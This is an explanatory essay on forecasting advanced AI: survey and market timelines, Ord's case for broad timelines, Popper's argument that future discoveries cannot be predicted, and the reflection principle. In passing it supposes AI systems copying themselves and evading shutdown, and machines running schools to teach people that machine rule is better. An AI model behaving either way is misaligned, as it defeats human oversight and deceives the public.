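The adversarial collaboration took place just after GPT-4 came out, and many forecasters have since moved to earlier dates. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the main methods for the research organisation RAND and found that forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved earlier over the past five years. The central estimates from markets and computing models are now in the 2030s. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, which the human researchers checked and revised.

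The forecasts are hard to compare because they are about different events. These are some of the best known, with two from the adversarial collaboration for comparison:

| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks | 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | 2032 |
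| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |
| AI researchers in 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, if science continues undisrupted | 2047 |
| The same researchers | Machines able to do every human occupation | 2116 |
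| Concerned group in 2023 | AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 |
| Sceptics in 2023 | The same | 2450 |

Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Patel is a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, and Erdil co-founded the research group Epoch AI.

The two dates from AI researchers come from a survey in which Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues questioned thousands of people whose work had appeared at leading AI conferences. The 69-year gap between the dates is odd, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task by 2047, it is hard to see which occupations would still be beyond them. The wording of a question evidently affects the answer strongly. Sarma and colleagues note that even when the definition stays the same, asking in a different way can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years.

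These answers also change quickly. In one year, the date researchers gave for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. Researchers surveyed by the same team also disagreed about the risks. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

Over five years, the average forecast on Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from its users, fell from about 50 years until AGI to about five. Metaculus uses fixed tests to decide when someone has built AGI, and the expected wait shortened even for a version that includes robotics tests. Fixed tests let people settle who was right, but a system might pass them without changing the world much, or change the world while failing one of them.

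Other researchers fix the year and ask what AI will be like by then. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists estimated the chance that each of several scenarios would best describe the world in 2030. On average, they put 47% on moderate progress, in which AI can finish coding tasks that would take a person five days and can run partly independent laboratories, and 14% on rapid progress, in which AI outperforms all humans at many tasks. These estimates cover only 2030, so they don't show when, if ever, the economists expected the rapid scenario to arrive.

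Most of the table is about what AI will be able to do, so the newer dates don't show that the sceptics of 2023 were wrong in their forecasts for 2450. The sceptics already expected very capable AI by 2100. Learning that it might arrive in 2035 would bring forward their forecast of capability, but it wouldn't resolve their doubts about what such AI would do to human control. To change their forecasts for 2450 much, someone would have to show that machines with these abilities would soon end up in control.

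Different definitions don't explain all the disagreement either. According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. They add that hardly any of the field's forecasts have come due, so nobody can tell which forecasters deserve more trust.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that most people who argue about whether transformative AI will come soon or late should instead spread their probability over a wide range of dates. His own median is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years. That leaves a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives by about 2029 and another 10% that it takes until at least the 2120s.

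He gives two reasons for such a wide range. First, well-informed people disagree, so anyone who picks a narrow range has to assume that nearly all the others are mistaken. A confident forecaster could answer that some of them are mistaken, and that understanding their errors is better than including them in an average. Second, the forecasters' own ranges are wide, which this objection doesn't address. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI very soon, yet his 80% interval for AI that matches top experts ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

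Ord uses Kokotajlo's forecast to show why a median is a poor guide to planning. By American presidential terms, it divides like this:

| When the AI arrives | Chance |
|---|---|
| Current term (to January 2029) | 28% |
| Next term (to January 2033) | 35% |
| The term after that (to January 2037) | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

The median, 2030, falls in the next term. A government that planned only for that term would be preparing for the most likely case, but it would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one. It might have no emergency plan in 2028, or it might not have trained the specialists it needed in 2040. Planning only for the single most likely year has the same problem. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that the AI would have arrived by then.

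Naming a single year also misleads the public. Forecasters may mean that arrival is equally likely before and after that year, but listeners take it as a deadline. *AI 2027* was meant as an illustration, but newspapers often treated it as a firm prediction, so Ord expects some people to dismiss the whole concern about AI if 2027 passes uneventfully.

He warns officials against using the uncertainty to pick whichever credible date is most convenient. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk just because experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. He also warns against waiting until the experts agree, which may not happen until transformative AI is almost here.

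Ord would divide effort between early and late arrival, giving early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would justify because people are least prepared for it. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little about early arrival. But he suspects that specialists who already work on AI risk may focus on it too much and neglect work that takes five years or more to produce results, such as starting a research field or training students.

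Ord's own example is a book, which he estimates needs about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. On that basis alone, a five-year project is the better choice if it would otherwise do more than 1.25 times as much good as one that takes effect at once. Ord's experience makes larger multiples seem possible. In 2009 he and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and 17 years later more than 10,000 people had joined.

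If transformative AI comes late, the world will have changed by the time it arrives. By 2035 other companies might lead the field, China might make its own advanced chips, and unemployment might have turned voters against AI. Ord therefore advises people preparing for a late arrival not to tailor their plans too closely to current conditions, and not to compromise their principles to please whoever is in power now.

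### The case for planning around early dates

Those who would put most of their effort into early dates can accept nearly all of this, including the wide range, and still point out that an hour of work does more good for some dates than for others. If transformative AI arrives in 2029, only the people working on the problem now will have had a chance to help, so each of them matters more. They also know roughly which companies and systems they would be dealing with, whereas someone preparing for 2045 has to guess. And if early arrival is more dangerous, there may be more harm to prevent.

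They add that preparing for AI to arrive early usually remains useful if it comes late, while preparing for it to arrive late is useless if it comes early. For example, a method for testing today's systems might help with later ones, but a student who starts a doctorate in 2026 can do little about a crisis in 2028.

Some of them also expect earlier dates than Ord does, giving about a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. If a five-year project would be too late to help once that happens, it loses half its expected value and must do twice as much good as a quick project to be worth choosing. If quick work is also three times as valuable because so few people are doing it, the slow project must do six times as much good.

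Ord already accepts part of this argument, granting that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. So the two sides differ less about dates than about how much extra good early work does and how well it lasts. I. J. Good's 1959 forecast of a useful artificial brain would have justified much urgent work on machines that nobody uses any more. The argument for early dates is therefore strongest for people who can do something useful at once, and weaker for someone with a rare chance to build an institution that might last for decades.

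Expecting AI soon doesn't settle what to do about it. If a safety problem would take ten years to solve and AI may arrive in three, trying to slow AI development might be better than starting research that probably won't be finished. Someone who expects a longer wait has more reason to do the research.

People could also shift their effort as the evidence changes. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners choose in advance which events would make them revise their plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or taking over more than half of AI research. After such an event, there might still be time for an emergency plan, but probably not for a new field of research.

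## Why future discoveries cannot be foretold in detail

In 1957 the philosopher Karl Popper published what he regarded as a proof that nobody can predict the future course of history. He argued that history depends on what people discover, and that nobody can know today what people will discover only later. If he was right, no amount of debate or evidence would let forecasters describe the year 2450 in much detail. But he applied his conclusion only to developments that new knowledge could influence, a limit that both his admirers and his critics sometimes forget.

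### Popper's five steps

As a young man in Vienna, Popper was drawn to communism for a time. Vaden Masrani's *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* quotes an interview in which Popper described its appeal. The communists claimed to know that their system was certain to come, so anyone who resisted it seemed partly to blame for the deaths in the struggle. Popper later called this a trap. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he attacked the belief behind it, which he called historicism. Historicism holds that the main job of social science is to predict history, and that it can do so by finding the laws or trends that drive events.

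He had worked out the book's main arguments by 1935, but he thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog essay on the book, explains that he believed he had since found an actual refutation. He outlined it in the preface:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
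3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that yields predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicists are aiming at something impossible.

Popper thought everyone had to accept the first step, even people who believe that ideas are only by-products of material conditions. The argument depends mostly on the second step, which he defended briefly by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", because if we could, we would know it today.

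The third step leaves room for some predictions about society. Popper wrote that the argument excludes predictions only to the extent that new knowledge may influence the events they describe. Economists can still test a theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions.

A demographer estimating how many 80-year-olds there will be in 2100 can be sure of an upper limit, because all of them are already alive and no discovery can raise the number of people born around 2020. How many of those people reach 80 depends partly on medicine. If researchers learn to slow ageing, today's estimates will be too low, possibly by a large margin.

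### Inventing the wheel by predicting it

Another philosopher, Alasdair MacIntyre, illustrated the second step with a story in his book *After Virtue*. In the Stone Age, one person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, spokes and hub, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just done it. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict a radically new concept, since the prediction would have to include the concept.

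The story works because the hard part of inventing the wheel is thinking of it. With many other inventions, the idea comes long before anyone can make the thing. People imagined flying machines for centuries before the Wright brothers, and anyone can describe a commercial fusion power station today, though nobody has built one. The same is true of machines more intelligent than people. In 1863 Samuel Butler described machines that would overtake humanity, but he could not build them.

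MacIntyre's story applies to the fundamental new ideas that John McCarthy thought researchers would need to reach advanced AI, and to whatever the machines themselves then discover. It gives no reason to doubt that people can predict advanced AI itself.

### A machine that tries to predict itself

Popper admitted that his short defence of the second step was not a proof. He published a proof in 1982, in *The Open Universe*, and credited its method to a personal communication from Alan Turing in about 1950. The proof is meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results.

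As Takács explains in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, the predictor in the proof has complete information about the laws of nature and can do any relevant calculation. Its only limitation is that it is a physical object and part of the system it is meant to predict. Suppose that at noon such a machine starts working out exactly what state it will be in at one o'clock, including every result it will have produced by then.

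1. It needs a full description of its own state at noon, and producing one takes time.
2. Its state at one o'clock depends on everything it does in the meantime, so it has to work through all of those actions as well.
3. Those actions include making the prediction. Each line it writes changes its memory, and the prediction must allow for the change.
4. Working through all its actions in full detail takes at least as long as performing them, and the description of its starting state takes extra time on top. It therefore finishes after one o'clock, when it can only report what has happened.

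A person who tried to keep a diary of everything they did, including writing the diary, would have the same trouble.

The fourth step holds only if the machine's prediction leaves nothing out. The machine could correctly predict at noon that it will still be calculating at one o'clock, and this would take no time. The proof therefore rules out a complete prediction of one's own future knowledge but allows a rough one.

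Popper applied the same reasoning to groups. Scientists who read one another's work behave like one large predictor, so he concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

An outsider might do better, since the outsider would be predicting someone else. But if the outsider tells the scientists what they will discover, the scientists will already know it. Popper called the influence of a prediction on what it predicts the "Oedipus effect", after the king in Greek myth whose parents made a prophecy come true by trying to prevent it. Takács adds that once people learn about their predictor, their actions depend partly on what the predictor does. The predictor then again has to predict itself.

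An outsider can avoid this by keeping quiet, but whether they stay quiet may depend on what they learn later. The outsider would also need to know most of what the scientists know and how they think. No human could do this for the whole of science. A sufficiently advanced AI system perhaps could, but it would probably make important discoveries of its own, and to predict history it would have to predict those too.

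Popper also considered whether someone could predict a discovery without understanding it, for example by predicting the shapes of the letters in a future scientific paper. It wouldn't help, because anyone who could predict the letters could write them down now, and other people could then read the paper and use it.

An earlier version of the proof, from 1950, relied partly on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, which shows that there are mathematical questions a consistent system cannot settle. Popper suggested that a computer could not predict whether it would later be able to answer such a question about its own information. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, found a simple way to avoid this problem. An engineer could build a predictor that prints an error message whenever it gets a mathematical question, and that response would be perfectly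 predictable. They thought Popper's other arguments from 1950 depended on the predictor having limited information about itself, and they wanted an example that would defeat a predictor without such limits.

### A box that does the opposite

Their example is a box with a red light and a green light. At 11:59, a predictor must announce which light will come on at noon by pressing a red or a green button. Each button turns on the light of the other color.

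Let P be the announced prediction and A what the box does, with 0 for red and 1 for green. The prediction is right if P = A, but the box is wired to do the opposite of what is announced, so A = 1 − P. Both equations hold only if P = ½, and P must be 0 or 1. The announced prediction is therefore always wrong, and more information about the box or a faster computer would not change that.

Any hobbyist could wire a box that lights green when the red button is pressed and red when the green button is pressed, so the problem doesn't depend on free will. Suppose the predictor always presses red when it can't find a consistent answer. Everyone, including the predictor, can then know in advance that the green light will come on. But the predictor still can't announce this by pressing green, because the red light would then come on instead.

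The example seems to conflict with the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's claim in 1814 that a mind that knew every force and the position of every object could calculate the whole future. Ismael (2019) argues in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that nothing inside the universe could be such a mind. Facts about the past determine the future only if none are missing, and an observer inside the universe can never be sure of having them all. If a star ten light years away flared up five years ago, nobody on earth can know about it yet, but its light will reach us in another five years.

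Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, thinks the paradox shows only that nobody can predict something while also acting to make the prediction false, and that gaps in the predictor's knowledge are irrelevant. This conclusion is more useful for forecasting because it shows how a prediction can defeat itself. The forecaster has to announce it in time for somebody to react, and somebody has to be both able and willing to prevent the predicted event. Forecasts kept secret could therefore still be right every time.

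Ismael's examples show that a prediction's effect on the outcome depends on the subject. A forecaster can ignore the effect of a prediction on the tides in New Zealand, but an election forecast affects who bothers to vote, and stock market traders act on one another's predictions all the time. Forecasts about AI, like election forecasts, can affect what they predict. Growing public concern led some of the worried participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration to lower their estimates of the risk of catastrophe, and warnings like theirs may have helped to cause that concern.

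A prediction can also help make itself true. If a computer is asked what answer it is about to display, any answer it displays will be correct. The case of an investor who announces that AI will transform an industry and then pays for the research is somewhat similar, because the funding may help bring about the change.

Forecasting a probability can avoid the problem in some cases. Suppose a crowd reacts gradually, so that if a forecaster announces a chance p of some event, the true chance becomes 1 − p. A forecast of 50% is then correct. Someone could still build a box that defeats this method, such as one that turns on the green light whenever the announced chance of green is 50% or less and the red light otherwise, but large groups of people rarely all change their behaviour at a single number.

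### Wolpert's two computers

David Wolpert, then a researcher at NASA, proved more generally in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems* that no computer in the universe can take a description of every system outside itself and always correctly predict what that system will do before it does it. This holds even if the computer is infinitely fast, includes human beings, or is given the right answer beforehand.

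The reasoning resembles the liar paradox, and a simplified version needs only two computers that answer yes or no. The first must predict whether the second will answer yes, and the second must predict whether the first will answer no. If the first says yes, it is right only if the second also says yes, but then the second is wrong, because the first did not say no. If the first says no, it is right only if the second also says no, but then the second is wrong, because the first did say no. At least one of them must make a mistake.

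Wolpert assumes that the universe is deterministic and could contain a second computer as powerful as the first. He considers the second assumption safe for any computer people could ever build. Since the questions here have only two possible answers, a predictor cannot avoid error just by being vague. But the theorem shows only that a predictor must sometimes be wrong, not how often. A machine that failed only on convoluted questions like these would still be very useful.

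### Expecting a discovery without knowing what it is

People often know that they will learn something without knowing what. Doctors starting a three-year drug trial can predict that by the end they will know much better whether the drug works. Sometimes people can also predict part of what they will learn. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev described an undiscovered element, and gallium, discovered four years later, closely matched his description. Popper could answer that Mendeleev had already made the important discovery, the pattern among the elements, and that finding gallium confirmed it. That is a fair answer, but it means that some later discoveries follow from what people know now.

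A forecaster can also describe an invention by what it does. The Stone Age forecaster could have said that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads, without mentioning a rim or a hub. He could then have predicted more trade between villages. Robin Hanson's conditional forecast about mass unemployment likewise depends only on machines being cheap and easy to copy, not on how they work.

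General forecasts miss the consequences that depend on details. Someone who predicted only an easier way to move loads would not have foreseen the potter's wheel, gears or clocks. The same is probably true of AI. A forecaster may be right that machines will do most scientific research by some date, yet not know what they will find or which discoveries will change how people live.

Popper's proof also allows forecasters to assign probabilities to possible discoveries, though they have to list the possibilities first. They can reserve 20% for "something nobody has thought of", but the consequences of such a discovery are hard to work out or prepare for.

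Popper's first step has a further difficulty. To conclude anything about the future, he must assume that knowledge will keep growing and influencing history, which is itself a modest general claim about the course of history. If civilisation collapsed, or a world government enforced a ban on research, new discoveries would matter less and some things would become easier to predict. His argument therefore shows only that if knowledge keeps growing, nobody can foresee the parts of history that depend on the details of what is learned.

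### Climate, AI and the difference between laws and trends

Masrani used Popper's argument against longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be among our highest moral priorities. Max Daniel, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, replied to him on an online forum. By Masrani's account, Daniel made several objections:

- Astronomers and climate scientists already make successful long-range predictions.
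- Popper may be right about "prediction" in a technical sense, but economic and technological change are unpredictable in that sense too, and nobody concludes that people should ignore them.
- Predicting the arrival of dangerous AI may be harder than predicting the climate in 2100, but it is the same kind of problem.
- A good forecast of warming in 2100 would be of little use if AI killed everyone in 2050.

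Masrani answered that climate forecasts rest on laws of nature, while AI forecasts rest on trends. A law of nature holds everywhere and always, which is why astronomers can say that Halley's Comet will return in 2061. A trend is only a pattern in what has happened so far, and it can stop. A child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at age two will not be fifty feet tall at age fifty. Popper thought that mistaking trends for laws was the central error of historicism.

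Daniel had mentioned *The Population Bomb* as proof that short-range forecasts also fail, but Masrani used the same book to support his own side. The book predicted famines in the 1970s by assuming that population would keep growing exponentially and that technology and society would not improve. Masrani argued that the forecast failed because its author treated a trend as a law and left out the growth of knowledge.

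Masrani is right that laws differ from trends, but this difference doesn't separate climate from AI as neatly as he suggests. We can predict from physics that more carbon dioxide will warm the planet, but not how much carbon dioxide people will emit in 2080, which depends on politics and on technologies that may not exist yet. A forecast of the temperature in 2100 needs both the physics and an estimate of emissions. Masrani cites a 2008 survey in which only 19% of climate scientists thought that models did a good job of predicting sea levels fifty years ahead. Climate scientists deal with the uncertainty about emissions by making conditional forecasts, one for each of several levels of emissions.

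AI forecasters can do the same. Daniel's own example was conditional: if computing kept getting cheaper at the old rate, a computer as powerful as a brain would cost a certain amount by a certain year. But forecasters have nothing as reliable as the greenhouse effect to connect the condition with the outcome. No known law lets them predict what happens to a society once machines outperform its members. So Daniel seems right that the difference is one of degree, but it is very large and grows the further ahead they look.

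A rough calculation shows how quickly trends become useless for prediction. If a trend has a 5% chance of ending in any given year, the chance that it is still going after ten years is about 60%, which is good enough for many plans. After fifty years the chance is about 8%, and after two hundred it is about 1 in 28,500. The falling price of computing is important to consider when planning for the next decade, but it is not a sound basis for claims about the year 2500.

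Masrani makes a similar complaint about estimates of how many people will ever live. One scenario in the longtermist literature assumes 10 billion lives per century for 10,000 centuries, which gives 100 trillion future lives. He sees this as a trend extended without limit. Its defenders could say that the scenario describes one possible future among several, in which case the multiplication is fine. But they would still have to say how likely that future is, and they can't derive that from a law or a trend.

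He goes too far when he calls the claim that people will build AGI within fifty years "completely nonsensical". Popper's argument doesn't show that it is. The claim is about something people can already describe, it has a deadline, and events could prove it false. It may be mistaken, but anyone who thinks so has to argue from the evidence about AI.

His comparison with communism is also only partly fair. The people caught in Popper's trap thought an outcome was certain and felt obliged to help it along. Someone who thinks AI might wipe out humanity, and tries to prevent it, doesn't regard the outcome as certain. The comparison better fits people who say that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, so they had better be the ones to build it.

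### Is every prediction about people a prophecy?

Two years after that dispute, Masrani found himself defending prediction.

In 2023 he disagreed on Twitter with Brett Hall, whose podcast explains the ideas of the physicist David Deutsch. Deutsch calls a statement about the future a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy if it claims knowledge nobody can have yet. Hall went further and said that all predictions involving people are prophecies.

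Masrani's *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* gives everyday examples of behaviour we can predict. A tenant can predict that the landlord will be upset if the rent stops coming, and economists predict that people will buy less of most things when the price rises. Masrani points out that Popper's conclusion was about the future course of human history, which is a much narrower subject than human behaviour.

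He also offers a proof that some predictions about people must come true. If every such prediction had to be wrong, the tenant would be wrong to say that the landlord will be upset and also wrong to say that the landlord won't be, which is a contradiction. But Hall could accept this and still say that nobody can have good reason to expect any particular prediction to be right. The landlord example answers that better than the proof does, because the tenant plainly has good reason to expect the landlord to be upset.

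Masrani illustrates his distinction with two forecasts by the economist Javier Milei, who had just won Argentina's presidential election. Milei estimated that if the government lifted its currency controls and confidence did not rise sharply, inflation would reach about 150% in the better case and 450% in the worse. He also wrote that technological progress would bring an economic "singularity" of radical abundance, but gave no date. Masrani accepts the first forecast as a prediction because anyone can check whether the conditions held and what followed. He classes the second with predictions of the course of history, which Popper ruled out.

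The forecast that the Sun will make the earth unlivable is well founded even though it is undated, so the lack of a date can't be what makes the second forecast a prophecy. Milei's forecast is weaker because it depends on discoveries that nobody has made and on what people will do with them. Deutsch has pointed out that even the Sun's distant future may depend on what people discover and do, because they might eventually learn to alter a star.

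### If research speeds up

Popper's argument contains no dates. The amount of new knowledge gained between a forecast and the event limits foresight, and years matter only because discoveries usually take time. If AI makes research faster, the same amount of new knowledge will arrive in fewer years, and forecasts will go out of date sooner.

Suppose that a forecast about society remains useful until researchers have made as much progress as they would in 30 years at today's pace. Nobody knows the true figure, and it surely varies by subject, but it makes the effect easy to see:

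| Pace of research | Years until 30 years' worth of progress | Years until 300 years' worth |
|---|---|---|
| As today | 30 | 300 |
| Twice as fast | 15 | 150 |
| Ten times as fast | 3 | 30 |
| Starts at today's pace and doubles every five years | about 12 | about 27 |

If discoveries came ten times faster than they do today, the world of 2056 would be as hard to foresee from 2026 as the world of 2326 is at today's pace. People now at school would live to face questions that seem to belong to the distant future.

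The evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether this will happen is mixed. AI achieved a gold-medal result at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad sooner than expected, but the people who set Olympiad problems already know the answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about how quickly machines will find answers that nobody knows yet.

Forecasters disagree about what comes next. Some think AI may well automate AI research within five years. Toby Ord's median date for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress, is 2038. Even the moderate scenario that economists thought most likely for 2030 includes partly autonomous laboratories, which might speed up some kinds of research considerably.

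These are opinions about the future, and the pace of discovery is hard to measure even today. Counting papers would give a machine credit for producing thousands of trivial ones. A better measure would be whether researchers were solving long-standing problems sooner, and whether the solutions led to new medicines or machines.

Much faster thinking might not speed everything up equally. A trial that follows patients for ten years takes ten years, however quickly a computer designed the drug. Factories take time to build, and a new idea has little effect on history until people use it. Mathematics and software could advance quickly while medicine and politics changed more slowly, so forecasts about each would go out of date at different rates.

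New knowledge also lets people predict some things further ahead. Nuclear physics let astronomers correct Wells's forecast for the Sun, but it also gave governments nuclear weapons and made the politics of the next few decades much harder to predict. Faster research could likewise improve forecasts about stars and climates while shortening the period over which anyone can predict how people will live.

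## What can be predicted about the beliefs of someone living centuries from now

A historian living in the year 2500 will probably know how the arrival of advanced AI turned out. If Popper was right, nobody today can work out in detail what people will discover before then. We can still say something about what she will believe, because what we expect her to believe has to be consistent with what we believe now.

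### Today's belief as an average of tomorrow's

The easiest case is one person's beliefs over a short time. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that machines will run most governments by 2100. A large study is due next year, and she expects it to either raise her probability to 70% or lower it to 10%. Her current 40% already determines how likely she should consider each result.

This follows from the law of total probability. To find the probability of a claim A, she can split the future into cases that don't overlap and that leave nothing out, and then add up what each case contributes:

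P(A) = P(up) × P(A if up) + P(down) × P(A if down)

"Up" is the case in which the study moves her to 70%. If she expects to read the study sensibly, then on the supposition that it will move her to 70%, she should already give A a 70% chance. In the other case she should give it 10%. So

0.4 = P(up) × 0.7 + (1 − P(up)) × 0.1

and P(up) must be one half. However many results are possible, today's belief should equal the average of the possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

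Forecasters can use this to check their own estimates. The median sceptic in the 2023 adversarial collaboration would have raised the chance of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1% if testers found that AI systems could copy themselves and evade shutdown. Someone who would change their estimate that much can consistently give the finding at most a 10% chance. If they gave it a higher chance, the average of their possible later estimates would exceed 0.1%, even if the opposite finding lowered their estimate to zero.

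The same check applies to forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which have moved earlier for several years. Anyone confident that their own forecast will keep moving earlier should make it earlier now.

A belief can still be much more likely to move one way than the other. Someone who gives a 1% chance to a catastrophe before 2100 should expect that figure to shrink a little in most years, as time passes without one. The small chance of a jump to 100%, if the catastrophe happens, balances these small, likely falls.

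### Trusting a later self

The derivation works only if the forecaster trusts her later judgement. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen made that trust a general requirement, the reflection principle. In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Spohn (2023) states the principle roughly as the rule that if you suppose you will hold certain probabilities tomorrow, you should hold the same ones today under that supposition.

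Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book argument, which relies on a set of bets that a person considers fair one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) gives a general version with four bets.

Suppose the forecaster still expects to move to 70% or 10% with equal chance, but her belief today is 50% instead of 40%. She might get there by giving the claim a 90% chance on the supposition that the study moves her up, and 10% on the supposition that it moves her down. A bookmaker sells her two things, at prices that are fair by her own probabilities:

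- For 90 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. She gets her 90 cents back if the study moves her down.
- For 10 cents, a side bet that pays 20 cents if the study moves her up.

If the study raises her confidence, she values the ticket at 70 cents and sells it back to him at that price. She has lost 20 cents on the ticket and made 10 cents on the side bet. If the study lowers her confidence, she gets a refund on the ticket but loses the 10 cents she paid for the side bet, so she is 10 cents poorer either way.

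The principle has well-known counterexamples. Someone who had soup for lunch today may be only 5% sure of it in a year, but that is no reason to doubt it now. Van Fraassen (1995) noted that his critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew the Sirens' song would cloud his judgement. Ulysses shouldn't adopt the beliefs he expects to have under its influence.

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday. If the coin landed tails, they make her forget that waking and wake her again on Tuesday. On Sunday she gives heads a probability of 1/2. Adam Elga argued that on Monday, when she can't tell which waking it is, she should give heads a probability of 1/3. She knows on Sunday that her belief will change, but she has no reason to change it yet. Monton (2002) argues that van Fraassen could treat the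 case much as he treats forgetting.

These cases also cast doubt on the bookmaker's argument. A bookmaker who knew about the Sirens could make money from Ulysses too, but that wouldn't show that Ulysses was wrong to distrust his later self. Briggs points out in *Distorted Reflection* that philosophers use the same kind of argument to defend conditionalization, the standard rule for changing beliefs in response to evidence. If the argument fails for reflection, they have to explain why it works for conditionalization.

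Steele and Stefánsson deal with such cases by restricting the principle to situations where a person expects to be at least as rational and well informed later as they are now, without interference from something like a mind-altering drug.

### When the later believer is somebody else

Some reasons for trusting one's own future self apply less strongly to a historian in 2500, because she is a different person. According to *Reflections on reflection*, van Fraassen thought that a person who states a probability makes a commitment. That might give someone a reason to stand by what they will say tomorrow, but nobody alive today can make commitments for a historian who hasn't been born.

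A better reason to trust the historian is that she may be an expert compared with us. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that reflection may be one case of a more general rule of deferring to experts. She counts as an expert on a question if she has all our relevant evidence and more, reasons at least as well as we do, and starts from assumptions we would accept.

If she might not meet those conditions, we can predict her beliefs without sharing them. Suppose someone today gives a 40% chance that handing control to machines will leave people better off. They think there is an 80% chance that historians in 2500 will work freely and know the answer. They give the other 20% to a world in which machines run the schools and teach everyone that people are better off, whether or not it is true. (All these figures are invented, and they assume that the machines are equally likely to control the schools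 whatever the true answer is.)

The chance that the historian answers yes is then 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2, or 52%. The person today should still give the claim a probability of only 40%. They can predict that later historians will on average think better of machine rule than they do, but this is no reason to think better of it now. If a time traveller told them that the historian had said yes, they should raise that probability to only about 77%, because the historian might have been taught to say yes.

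The historian may also not exist. If someone gives a 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity before 2100, any human historian in 2500 will be certain that it didn't, because there would be no human historians if it had. Averaging only those historians' beliefs would wrongly reduce the 20% to zero. The law of total probability applies only if the cases cover every possibility, including the one in which no humans survive.

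### More certain, but in which direction?

When the averaging rule holds, we can expect the later believer to be more certain than we are. A simple measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no claim is p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For the forecaster's 40%, the uncertainty is 0.24. After the study it will be either 0.21 (at 70%) or 0.09 (at 10%), which average 0.15. The expected uncertainty never rises, however the possible beliefs are spread.

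Uncertainty can still rise in a particular case. Someone who gives a claim a 10% probability might have a 20% chance of moving to 50% and an 80% chance of moving to zero. They will probably become certain that the claim is false, but they may become far less certain than they were before.

A historian centuries from now who has good records will know for certain whether machines ran most governments by 2100. A forecaster who now thinks there is a 40% chance of this should therefore expect a 40% chance that the historian will be sure it happened and a 60% chance that she will be sure it didn't. These odds only restate the forecaster's present belief, so imagining what the historian will conclude provides no new evidence.

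A forecaster can still expect someone to find an answer without knowing what it will be, as doctors do when they start a drug trial. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. By September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 and then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI system. Someone who couldn't solve any of the problems could have predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon solve most of them, given how fast it was improving at mathematics.

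Such a forecast is consistent. Suppose the answer to a problem is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and a forecaster who has no idea which gives each number a 0.1% chance. She can also be 90% sure that an AI system will find the answer within two years. She then expects the system to be nearly certain of one number, but the probability she expects it to give any particular number, such as 417, still averages 0.1% across the possible answers.

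The FrontierMath problems already had known answers, but not every question about the far future has an answer to find. A dated statement about 2100 can be checked by 2101 if somebody keeps records. People may still be arguing in 2500 about whether the machines of 2100 were conscious, even if they know far more about machines than we do.

The problems and answers can also be wrong. When Epoch AI released the corrected set in June 2026, it dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The 5% and the 97.6% are therefore scores on somewhat different tests. Centuries from now, observers may have found mistakes in many of our current questions about AI and replaced them with questions we wouldn't understand.

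### Possibilities nobody has thought of

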